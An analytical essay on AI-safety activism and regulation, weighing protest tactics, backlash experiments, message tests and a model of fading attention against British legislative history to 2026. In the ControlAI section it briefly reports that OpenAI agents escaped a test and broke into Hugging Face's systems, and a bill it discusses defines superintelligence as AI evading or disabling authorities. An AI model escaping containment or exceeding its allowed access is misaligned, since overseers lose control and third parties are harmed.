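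The threat of losing votes is easier to see in Germany. After the Fukushima meltdown in 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel faced mass protests and a challenge from the Greens in state elections. She suspended nuclear power and ordered a review that ended in a phase-out, although she had extended the plants' operating lives the year before, which was worth around €73 billion in extra profits to energy companies. The accident, the protests and the approaching election all favored a phase-out, and Harrison credits protest with only part of the result.

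Cage-free egg campaigns are a closer comparison for company promises. Animal-welfare groups pressed food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a set date, and threatened those that refused with bad publicity. By the campaigners' own counts, companies have kept most of the pledges that have come due. Those counts leave out pledges with later deadlines, which may be harder to keep. The promise is also unusually easy to verify, because a company either buys eggs from caged hens or it doesn't, while a promise to "develop AI responsibly" includes nothing comparable for campaigners to check.

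### How well the comparisons fit AI

Harrison selected technologies that people had managed to restrain and where protest might have contributed. These cases can show that success is possible, but not how often campaigns fail. The selection may also miss some successes, because once a technology has disappeared, people tend to assume it was never viable and forget who opposed it.

Several of the successful campaigns followed a harm that anyone could understand. Hiroshima came before the movements against nuclear weapons, and the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 came before the strict international rules on CFCs. AI had produced no comparable harm when Harrison wrote in October 2023. The GM case suggests that campaigns can succeed without a disaster, as long as some other event alarms the public and organised groups are ready to use it.

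Competition between suppliers makes AI harder to restrain than GM food. A supermarket that drops GM ingredients can keep its customers by selling them other food, but an AI company that stops training new models falls behind the companies that continue. France could keep GM crops out of French fields without anyone else's agreement, but a French ban on training powerful models would not stop American or Chinese companies. When Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, downloads of software that disguises a user's location rose by 400 per cent. Harrison thought the United States might still manage a temporary pause alone because it controls the supply of advanced chips.

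Military interests don't always defeat a campaign, since Sweden and Kazakhstan both gave up nuclear weapons. But both governments had other reasons. Swedish leaders doubted that a small arsenal would deter anyone and wanted the money for the welfare state, and the United States helped pay for Kazakhstan's disarmament. A US government that believes AI will decide its rivalry with China has much less reason to give way, so even the low estimates for these two countries may be too high as a guide to AI.

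Substitutes also helped in the case of CFCs. In Britain, the aerosol industry dropped its opposition to CFC rules after a boycott campaign by Friends of the Earth. But DuPont, a leading producer, had already realised by the mid-1980s that regulation could create a profitable market for its replacement chemicals. No AI company has a replacement for its most capable models ready to sell. Campaigners can answer that a halt to training new systems would leave existing ones in use, so the public would not have to give anything up. But the companies and their investors, who have the lobbyists, would still lose the profits they expect from future models.

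The biotechnology industry spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, and Harrison thought in 2023 that AI companies were probably spending less. Campaigners have probably lost that advantage. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a network of political committees that backs candidates favourable to AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It spends on elections, where campaigners hoped public opinion would give them an advantage over industry.

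Time may be a greater difficulty for those who expect dangerous AI soon. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which overcame an industry deeply embedded in the economy. But the campaign's organisers founded their committee in 1787, Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and full abolition took about three more decades.

Harrison was pessimistic about a pause mainly because it had few allies in office, whereas European opponents of GM crops had Green ministers to work with. Harrison thought AI protesters could more plausibly raise awareness and widen the range of acceptable policies than win a pause themselves. Elmore can now point to Romney, but he had left the Senate before making the statement she quotes.

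## The view that confrontation costs more than it wins

Some people who want strict AI rules, and many who don't, think confrontational campaigns do more harm than good. They argue that alarming warnings and disruptive protests turn people against the rules that campaigners want. They also argue that experts whom officials trust write the rules, and that officials embarrassed by a campaign may stop consulting those experts. Either worry could be justified without the other. Voters might ignore a blockade that makes a minister's staff stop returning calls, or officials might keep meeting experts while voters tire of being frightened.

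### The backlash of 2024

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter "AI Panic", makes the backlash argument in *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone*, on the technology site Techdirt. On her account, raising alarm worked well at first. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said there would be no humans left in the near future, and then spoke at a Senate forum on AI. Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture doubted that humanity would survive the century, and later addressed the House of Lords. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety put the probability of doom at 80 per cent before working with a California senator on SB 1047.

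The campaigners' proposals then became stricter. Several groups wanted to ban or tightly control any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The Center for AI Safety's proposed limit for open models, which anyone can download and modify, would have banned Llama 2, a Meta model already in use. Another plan was for a 20-year pause. Weiss-Blatt thinks such limits looked ridiculous once newer models had passed them without disaster.

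She cites the EU's AI Act and California's SB 1047 as cautionary tales. Gabriele Mazzini, the AI Act's lead author, said it might have set the bar too high. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, reported that regulation was holding back young technology companies in Europe. In California, academics and start-up founders formed a coalition against SB 1047, and the governor vetoed it. She concludes that people who listen to doomsday warnings pass vague, extreme rules and then regret them.

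But the complaints Weiss-Blatt cites are about the rules themselves, and companies would probably have made them no matter who had asked for the rules. Mazzini worried about legal uncertainty, and Draghi about barriers to growth. Weiss-Blatt also cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the difficulty of offering a video generator in Europe, but she adds in a note that he probably also meant the EU's older laws on data protection and digital markets, which had nothing to do with fear of extinction. Better evidence of backlash would be officials who once supported a rule but turned against it because the warnings had put them off.

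A narrower version of her argument is more plausible. Alarm may produce overly broad rules, which give opponents more to attack later. Tegmark, Leahy and Hendrycks, all on her list of campaigners, got meetings with lawmakers in the same period as they made their most alarming statements, which counts against the worry about losing access.

### What inside work stands to lose

Even supporters of public pressure tend to agree that experts should write the rules. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology founder who wants a mass movement on AI, criticises a recent British AI bill for loose, emotive definitions and concludes that specialists should do the drafting. The post also credits ControlAI's three full-time staff with persuading more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. A mass movement would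 need far more people to get that kind of support, and might lose some of it if one party adopted the cause as its own.

Confrontation could endanger the work of experts who meet with officials, because opponents of regulation can tell those officials that the experts belong to the same movement as protesters who chain themselves to doors. Passers-by also learn little from a street protest about who organised it, which makes that link easier to suggest.

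There is little evidence that officials react this way. The civil-society groups kept their joint submission vague out of fear, but that doesn't show how officials would have responded to a blunter one. Public backing from a hundred parliamentarians also only puts an issue on the agenda.

### Extreme tactics in experiments

Experiments can test how the public reacts, though not how officials do. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, three of them preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. The movements included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion, and the extreme actions included blocking highways and vandalising property. Participants supported a movement less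 when it used more extreme actions. The last three experiments examined this reaction in more detail and found that people judged the actions immoral and felt less emotional connection to the movement, and so identified with it less. The dilemma in the title is that the same actions may draw attention and put pressure on institutions.

Two of the same researchers then tested for a radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two experiments with 2,772 people. In the animal rights experiment, participants read about two groups in turn. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics. It wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all human use of animals. Its members used either moderate tactics, holding peaceful marches and teach-ins, or radical ones, blocking traffic,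 pouring blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and in some cases advocating violence against farmers. Everyone read the same description of the second group, which held peaceful demonstrations. The other experiment repeated the design with climate groups, on a different scale.

| Average score | First group peaceful | First group extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support for the first group | 3.94 | 2.99 |
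| Animal rights: support for the second, moderate group | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate: support for the moderate group | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Climate: willingness to act for the moderate group | 48.9 | 53.1 |

The moderate group's gain in support was small, about one-seventh of a standard deviation in both experiments. In the animal-rights experiment, the extreme group lost four times as much support as the moderate group gained. Simpson and colleagues explain the gain as a contrast effect: people identify more with the moderates because their tactics look milder next to the extreme ones.

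The two papers are consistent. Feinberg and colleagues measured support for the movement that took the extreme action, and the 2022 experiments also found that extreme tactics reduced support for the group that used them. The gain in the 2022 experiments went to a separate group that did not use such tactics. Newspaper readers who can tell PauseAI from Stop AI may react as people did in those experiments, but readers who think of both as "the AI protesters" may turn against both.

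Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design encourages participants to contrast the two groups, because they read about one straight after the other. With more time in between, people may confuse the two. Support also depended on the first group's tactics, not its aim. When that group had a moderate aim, its extreme tactics raised support for the second group from 4.90 to 5.32. When it had a radical aim, they raised support only from 5.12 to 5.17. The difference between those gains could be due to chance, but Stop AI combines blockades with a demand for a ban, so its effect on PauseAI may be closer to the smaller gain. The fracking experiment by Dasch and colleagues, in which moderates gained nothing, is another reason not to count on a benefit.

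James Özden, the founder of Social Change Lab, objects that these experiments leave out the main reason for using disruptive tactics, which is to reach more people. In his critique of *Feinberg et al., 2020*, he notes that the researchers made sure every participant heard about the protest, whether it was moderate or extreme. Outside a laboratory, far more people hear about soup thrown at a Van Gogh than about a peaceful march. An action that wins less support per viewer could therefore win more overall, but only if the average viewer still moves in the campaigners' favour. If the average viewer moves against them, wider coverage loses them more support.

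Some British evidence suggests that disruption can make an issue more prominent while making the activists less popular. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a randomised trial in which some people read an article about disruptive protests. Reading one increased the share who named the environment as a top national problem by 13 per cent, from a baseline of 13 per cent, and support for three environmental policies by 3 per cent. It reduced the share who saw themselves as environmentalists by 5 per cent and had no measurable effect on what people intended to do. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes University of Queensland research that also suggests such protests increase antipathy towards the groups and possibly concern about the climate.

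Real protests have not always produced the backlash critics expect. Social Change Lab commissioned three YouGov surveys, of about 2,000 people each, before, during and after most of a wave of road and oil-site protests by the climate group Just Stop Oil. It found no loss of support, though it gives surveys of this kind little weight. The lab found that disruptive animal-rights protests did short-term harm, including to people's attitudes towards animals, but says in *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* that later research suggests the harm doesn't last. If the harm does fade, a blockade is most damaging just before a vote.

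### Which warnings make people willing to act

The backlash argument concerns the message as much as the tactics. In March 2026 Social Change Lab ran a preregistered trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. The lab tested 11 arguments, including environmental damage, job losses, surveillance, biased algorithms and human extinction, according to its account in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*. The environmental argument made participants most willing to act, and the extinction argument least.

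*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives scores from the lab's index of willingness: 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab scaled the index to its strongest argument. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent of readers were willing to act, and the gap in actual willingness could be much smaller than the scores imply.

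The index records what people said they would do. The trial also offered a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter of participants signed it. But that total isn't broken down by argument, so it can't show whether people who read about the environment signed more often than those who read about extinction. Signing a petition during a survey is also much easier than going to a meeting. The lab's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned to test intentions and actions separately and warned that messages might work in an experiment but fail outside it.

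Anger was the emotion most closely associated with willingness to act. That doesn't mean campaigners should try to make people angrier, because people already inclined to act may get angry more easily. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* covers research in which outrage led people to share petitions, and sharing predicted more signatures. After accounting for sharing, however, outrage was associated with fewer signatures.

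Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that extinction was the weakest theme, in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the most mobilising themes in their test, but in Social Change Lab's British trial jobs came well behind the environment. The finding that extinction is a weak theme therefore looks firmer than any advice about which harm should replace it. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages do poorly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, struggle to imagine very rapid change, and see no role for themselves in a story where everyone dies.

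Failing to persuade many people is different from turning them against the cause. The technology founder's post cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, with 10,800 British and American participants, in which reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. The same post reports that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, according to the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI. That fall would support the backlash argument only if the earlier and later surveys asked similar people the same question. It also seems to conflict with the rising concern that the CeSIA post describes.

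Changing the message also has a drawback, because people who organise over water and electricity bills may win rules on nothing else. A 2025 Social Change Lab article in Waging Nonviolence noted that resistance to AI was still local and aimed at specific harms. The technology founder hopes such campaigns will lead to measures that also help with catastrophic risks, such as incident reporting and independent oversight, but calls this the least proven part of the argument.

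### Stop AI and the attack on Altman's home

Stop AI has confronted an AI company more directly than most campaigners. The arrests at OpenAI's doors led to a trial, and in November 2025 the San Francisco Public Defender's Office served Altman with a subpoena for the case while he was on stage at a public event.

The group then split. One of its leaders said that the co-founder Sam Kirchner punched him in late 2025 during a disagreement about the organisation. Stop AI expelled Kirchner, who disappeared within days. The remaining members feared he might attack OpenAI and, as a non-violent group should, warned the company and the police. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026. Much of the coverage of Stop AI that winter was about him, so the group had press attention but no longer controlled what the coverage was about.

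Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that a Molotov cocktail hit Altman's San Francisco home early on 10 April 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Within 48 hours police also arrested two people, reportedly unconnected to the first suspect, for shooting at the house, then released them while they investigated.

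Weiss-Blatt had warned in 2024 that some believers in an AI apocalypse were becoming dangerously radical, and that one person would be enough to do harm. The allegations fit her warning, but they don't show that a peaceful campaign made the attack more likely, because the suspect could have found the same ideas in a bestselling book. Still, campaigners who tell thousands of strangers that a few named executives may kill everyone have to consider how the least stable listener might react.

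It is harder to establish whether the attack changed public opinion. People who work on AI were quick to condemn it, while many social media users joked about it or cheered, but neither group is representative of voters. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, by Tom Swartz of the polling firm Change Research, provides a useful baseline. The firm surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April and found that a majority favored stricter AI rules, even if America might lose its lead over China as a result. To show that the attack turned voters against regulation, a later poll would have to ask the same question and find less support. According to the technology founder's post, Illinois enacted an AI safety law almost unanimously in early July, so the attack evidently didn't make such laws too embarrassing to support there.

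Transformer reached a different conclusion than Weiss-Blatt. A protest outside Anthropic's office that March had attracted between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly earnest white men with signs full of inside jokes. Transformer's article argues that the movement needs a broader base, which would mean more public campaigning.

### The campaigners' reply

Campaigners answer that insiders had little access worth protecting. In AI Now's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, Amba Kak, who helps run the research institute, says policy work will fail unless campaigners build power from below by showing people how AI affects their material lives. The meeting counts from Brussels support the point about access. In Britain, according to the technology founder's post, AI companies and their allies had more than 530 ministerial-level meetings and outnumbered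 every other voice by 8.7 to 1. An expert who gets so few of the meetings may have less access to lose than the critics suppose.

California's privacy law shows how outside pressure can strengthen people inside government. Campaigners had a strict measure ready for the ballot, and legislators passed a milder law within a week to keep it off. Voters expanded that law two years later. This kind of pressure is confrontational in that it can defeat officials, but it doesn't require disruption such as blocking roads, so opponents have little to film.

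80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* gives another reason to warn loudly. Politicians fear blame for a disaster, especially one they were warned about, so a public warning makes doing nothing riskier for them. That could help even if few voters act on the warning today, but it depends on voters remembering who gave the warning and who ignored it.

### Where the three views part

The three views differ on what happens to attention after a peak. If publicity fades, interest should return to about its old level, and campaigners can use it only until then. If pressure builds, each peak should leave concern higher than before. A lasting backlash would leave people less willing to listen than they were at the start.

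People also disagree about whether companies will keep their promises. Those who think publicity fades expect a company to drop a burdensome promise when reporters move on. Supporters of pressure expect it to keep promises that outsiders can check and punish it for breaking. Defenders of inside work trust commitments that a company's own staff helped to write more than those it made to end bad publicity.

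Keeping a law is a harder test than passing it, because opponents can try again to weaken or repeal it. Public pressure should help most at this stage if voters notice an attempt at repeal. Weiss-Blatt's argument implies that lawmakers will scale back laws passed in alarm once the costs become clear. Downs would expect many of these laws to outlast the public attention that produced them.

The hardest disagreement to settle is over what caused a law to pass. A campaigner, a lobbyist and a legislator may each claim credit for the same law, and an accident may have contributed more than any of them.

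## How fast attention to AI risk falls compared with the time a law takes

The disagreement about what happens to attention after a peak is the easiest of these to test. Attention to AI risk peaked sharply in 2023, and governments have since had more than three years to act on it.

### From the pause letter to Bletchley

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. About a week later, the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a six-month pause. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the businessman Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. On 29 March the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought six months was far too short, called in Time for a complete shutdown of AI development. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, left Google to warn about the dangers of AI.

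The Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement on 30 May. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, although the pause letter had asked companies like theirs to stop training. The statement was easier for them to sign because it called reducing extinction risk a global priority without asking for any specific action. David Krueger, the academic who suggested it, had wanted a single sentence so that more people could agree with it.

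Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement online and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in the months before Sunak's government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November, the White House and 10 Downing Street both discussed whether AI could end humanity. President Biden issued his executive order on AI at the end of October.

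The letters don't account for all of this. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT drew interest and investment to AI, and that worry about extinction then followed. One letter was published a week after GPT-4, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the model's release. Still, Sunak's comment was a response to the statement itself, and he made it before anyone was giving credit for a summit.

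Neither the order nor the summit needed a vote in a legislature, so governments could finish both within about seven months of the pause letter.

### Searches during and after the peak

Google searches for extinction risk from AI, and for the people who warn about it, rose in spring 2023 and later fell back towards their usual level. Critics such as the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru had worried that this interest would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing, but searches for those harms mostly went up.

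| Search topic | Change after the spring peak | Estimated effect of interest in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| AI ethics | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| Copyright | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group | +0.3 | +0.3 |

The middle column compares the months after the peak with the months between ChatGPT's launch and the peak. All the figures are in standard deviations, so they compare each topic with its own usual fluctuations and can't show which topic was more popular. The last column comes from a simple model of searches since January 2022. The model assumes that general interest in AI is the only thing that affects both interest in extinction and interest in the other topic. This is certainly too simple, so the last column is weak evidence.

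Copyright is the critics' best case because the estimated effect is negative and statistically distinguishable from zero. But searches for copyright still rose more than those for any other topic in the table, and many of those searches had nothing to do with AI.

Funding didn't stop either. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. On 1 November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. Grants take months to arrange, so these could reflect decisions made before attention peaked.

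Searches measure curiosity, which may fade faster than concern. The comparison also shows only the direction of change. Calculating a half-life would require monthly search figures for extinction risk itself.

### Do extinction headlines displace other worries?

Experiments can answer this more directly. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three of them, all preregistered:

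| Date | Participants |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2024 | 3,000 Americans |
| 21 May 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons |
| 13 June 2024 | 4,800 Americans |

Participants in the main groups each read five headlines with short introductions. Depending on the group, the headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

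Extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower ratings of present harms. The most worrying result was in the second experiment, where people who read extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests some will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold. In the larger third experiment, the estimate was slightly positive and indistinguishable from zero.

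Participants in every group considered present harms more likely than extinction. This fits the message tests in the previous section, where extinction was the weakest theme.

In these ratings, a person can give every danger nine out of ten, but a government has to choose what to put in its legislative programme. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

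In 2023, policymakers varied in how much attention they gave to AI's present harms. At Bletchley, three of the four roundtables about risk covered subjects related to extinction, and the other covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international and national processes were better suited to present harms. Biden's order, issued days earlier, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses.

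### A simple model of fading attention

Downs's cycle describes the shape of public interest without giving it a speed. A formula borrowed from radioactive decay adds one:

A(t) = B + S × 2^(−t/h)

Here A(t) is attention t months after a peak, B is the level at which attention settles, S is the height of the peak above B, and h is the half-life, the time it takes for attention above B to fall by half.

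For example, if attention peaks at 90 and its lasting level is 10, the excess starts at 80. With a half-life of two months, the excess falls to 40 after two months, 20 after four, 10 after six and 5 after eight, when total attention is 15. The two-month half-life is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic, so the table below also uses six months.

| Interval | Length | Excess left, two-month half-life | Excess left, six-month half-life |
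|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter to Bletchley summit | 7 months | 9% | 45% |
| California's SB 53, introduction to signature | 9 months | 4% | 35% |
| Introduction of SB 1047 to signature of SB 53 | 20 months | 0.1% | 10% |
| EU AI Act, proposal to Parliament's vote | 35 months | under 0.001% | 2% |

The table overstates how much attention fades before a law passes, because it assumes that a bill begins on the day attention peaks, and few do. The AI Act already existed in draft when the extinction statement came out, and Parliament voted on it about nine and a half months later. A campaign that starts without a bill can still expect most of its publicity to be gone by the final vote, unless the half-life of attention is much longer than six months.

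In the model, campaigners need a much higher peak to prolong attention substantially, because doubling S delays the decline by exactly one half-life. With a two-month half-life, doubling the peak doubles the excess attention left eight months later, but making the same excess last eight months longer requires a peak sixteen times as high.

A rise in B doesn't decay. Suppose that ministers will work on a subject only while attention stays above some level C. If C is higher than B, they will do so for

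t* = h × log₂(S ÷ (C − B))

months. With the numbers above and C at 30, t* is four months. Adding 80 points to the peak extends it to six. Adding 10 points to the lasting level also extends it to six, and adding 20 keeps the subject above the threshold permanently. Real ministers have no such fixed threshold, but the comparison explains why a small group of voters who never lose interest may be worth more to a campaign than a week of front pages.

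The model leaves out a lot. Attention rarely falls along a smooth curve, and the formula treats B as fixed, although the three views differ on whether a peak in attention changes B.

### Whether the lasting level rose

To measure B, a pollster would have to put the same question to similar people every few months from 2023 onwards, including months with little AI news. The figures already quoted don't come from a survey like this and shouldn't be plotted on one graph. The reported fall in concern about losing control of AI may compare different questions, the count of members of Congress can hardly go down, and Elmore's ranking of Americans' worries covers a single moment.

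News counts have different gaps. Bruinsma and colleagues discuss research by Nguyen, which found that 47 per cent of articles centred on AI explicitly addressed risks, but that mentions of risk declined around 2020 and 2021, before chatbots were widely known. Bruinsma and colleagues' own Swedish articles stop on 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, so they cover the peak in attention but almost none of what followed.

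The subject of attention may also change even if the amount does not fall. Swedish opinion pages shifted towards short-term risks from 2022. *Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) studied EU policy documents and media articles around ChatGPT's release and the AI Act, and found themes including cybersecurity, unequal access to computing power, and education. A campaigner who wants rules on hiring algorithms might find a higher B in such material, but one who wants a ban on superintelligence might not. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* says that communication centred on extinction has failed to produce sustained mobilisation, though several of its authors work for organisations that want to provide an alternative to it.

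Bruinsma and colleagues cite a Swedish study by Shehata and Strömbäck, in which people came to see an issue as more important over time if traditional news media covered it heavily, but not if it was low on the media's agenda. If the same is true of AI, a campaign should gain more from steady coverage than from the same number of articles within two weeks, and a campaign too small to get much coverage may gain nothing.

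A run of incidents can look like a rise in B. If a shock of the same size arrives every two months and the half-life is two months, the excess eventually stays at or above the height of a single shock. With eight months between shocks, it falls to about one fifteenth of that height before the next one. The polls from autumn 2026 came after months of incidents involving AI agents, so it will take a quiet period to tell whether they show a lasting change in public opinion or overlapping peaks.

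Lasting attention to AI in general is probably higher than it was in 2022, if only because so many more people now use it. It is much less certain that lasting attention to extinction risk has also risen.

### Britain promises a law

Britain's prime minister responded personally to the 2023 letters, and the country hosted the summit that followed. If publicity could lead to a law, Britain was a good candidate to pass one.

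Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That July, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws, was more cautious. According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, it said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". People expected a draft bill by the end of 2024, but none appeared.

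Britain's original AI bill was fairly narrow and would have required companies to submit large language models to the country's AI Security Institute for testing, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian news report. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, instead planned a "comprehensive" bill, also covering copyright, for the next parliamentary session. The report attributes the delay to a wish to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment.

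The reported reason was pressure from abroad and from business, and fading publicity may only have made it easier for the government to give way. The same report cites a survey in which 88 per cent of Britons thought the government should have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk, but the government evidently didn't expect many of them to vote on the issue. Making the bill comprehensive probably hurt its chances, because it tied the testing requirement to a bitter dispute between AI companies and musicians.

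By November 2025 ministers were describing the existing rules as adequate. The government said in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that AI "is already regulated in the UK". In March 2026 Computer Weekly reported that 20 months had passed since the King's Speech without a bill or a consultation. In May the minister Kanishka Narayan told the Commons, according to Westminster Brief, that the government was ensuring regulation "at the point of use". That generally means rules for whoever uses an AI system, such as a hospital or a bank, whereas the manifesto had promised rules for the developers.

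Members of Parliament can propose bills without the government, but such bills rarely become law. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists one such bill's first reading in the House of Lords on 4 March 2025 and no later stage.

### ControlAI works between the peaks

ControlAI tried to solve the problem of fading attention by recruiting the legislators who would have to vote. It lobbies them privately, one at a time, but also asks them to declare their support publicly, which gives it material for a campaign. In the model's terms, this is an attempt to raise B inside Parliament, where a few dozen people can keep a subject under discussion.

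Parliament kept returning to the subject. The MP who opened a Commons debate on AI on 10 December 2025 thanked Joseph Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI for their help in preparing it (Parallel Parliament, 2025). On 8 January 2026 a peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Peers raised superintelligence again on 26 January (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

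All three came before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They are modest evidence that attention in Parliament no longer depended on a crisis. However, the period was not completely quiet, since the MP who wrote LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) had recently signed a new open letter calling for a ban. It's also impossible to say how much had changed without a count of similar debates in 2024.

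The group then worked with the Labour MP Alex Sobel on an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill on protecting essential services. The amendment would have let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, more than ten MPs from several parties supported it. After the Hugging Face attack, Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that the House of Lords should take up the amendment in the autumn, but the government rejected the idea, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

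On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that ControlAI drafted it. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security by displacing, evading or disabling the authorities responsible for it. Waiting for a system to demonstrate this ability would be unsafe, so the bill would also have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the inputs that might contribute to building one. The stated main purpose of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is to prevent such systems within the United Kingdom. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on similar legislation in the United States.

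Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue an international agreement. The MPs and peers included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

The government refused to back the ban but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Sobel had introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short slot to argue for a new law. Parliament scheduled its second reading for 13 November, but Mondaq expected the bill to go little further without government support.

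King and colleagues' legislative logic predicts that support shrinks as the commitment grows. ControlAI has about a hundred public supporters, while 70 people signed the letter and about ten backed the amendment. These numbers fit the prediction but are weak evidence for it, because the amendment came before the letter, only MPs could sponsor it, and more might have voted for it than sponsored it. A vote in the Commons would be a much better test.

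### The institute that survived

Britain did get a lasting institution from 2023, though not a law. It set up the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models and study their risks. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the annual budget of its American counterpart at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of the British institute's.

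The institute outlasted both the Conservative government that created it and the department that housed it. *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Verdantix, reports that Burnham broke up the department in July 2026 and moved the institute under a new AI Taskforce. The institute is durable by the two-year standard, and its history fits Downs's observation that bodies created at the height of public attention tend to last.

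The institute cannot make companies cooperate. The shelved bill would have made testing compulsory, but without it the institute depends on what developers choose to share. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* noted in October 2026 that the institute had "once again" received early access to major American models, which implies that the access had lapsed. Ministers could also close the institute without repealing a law. It has survived partly because officials find it useful and partly because it has never stopped a company from doing anything, so nobody has had much reason to attack it.

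### Burnham changes his mind

Shortly before Andy Burnham took office, Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for him. That July, the UK government announced his AI Taskforce, whose job was to improve public services and increase growth. In October Narayan, by then in the cabinet, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told ITPro that Narayan's announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers.

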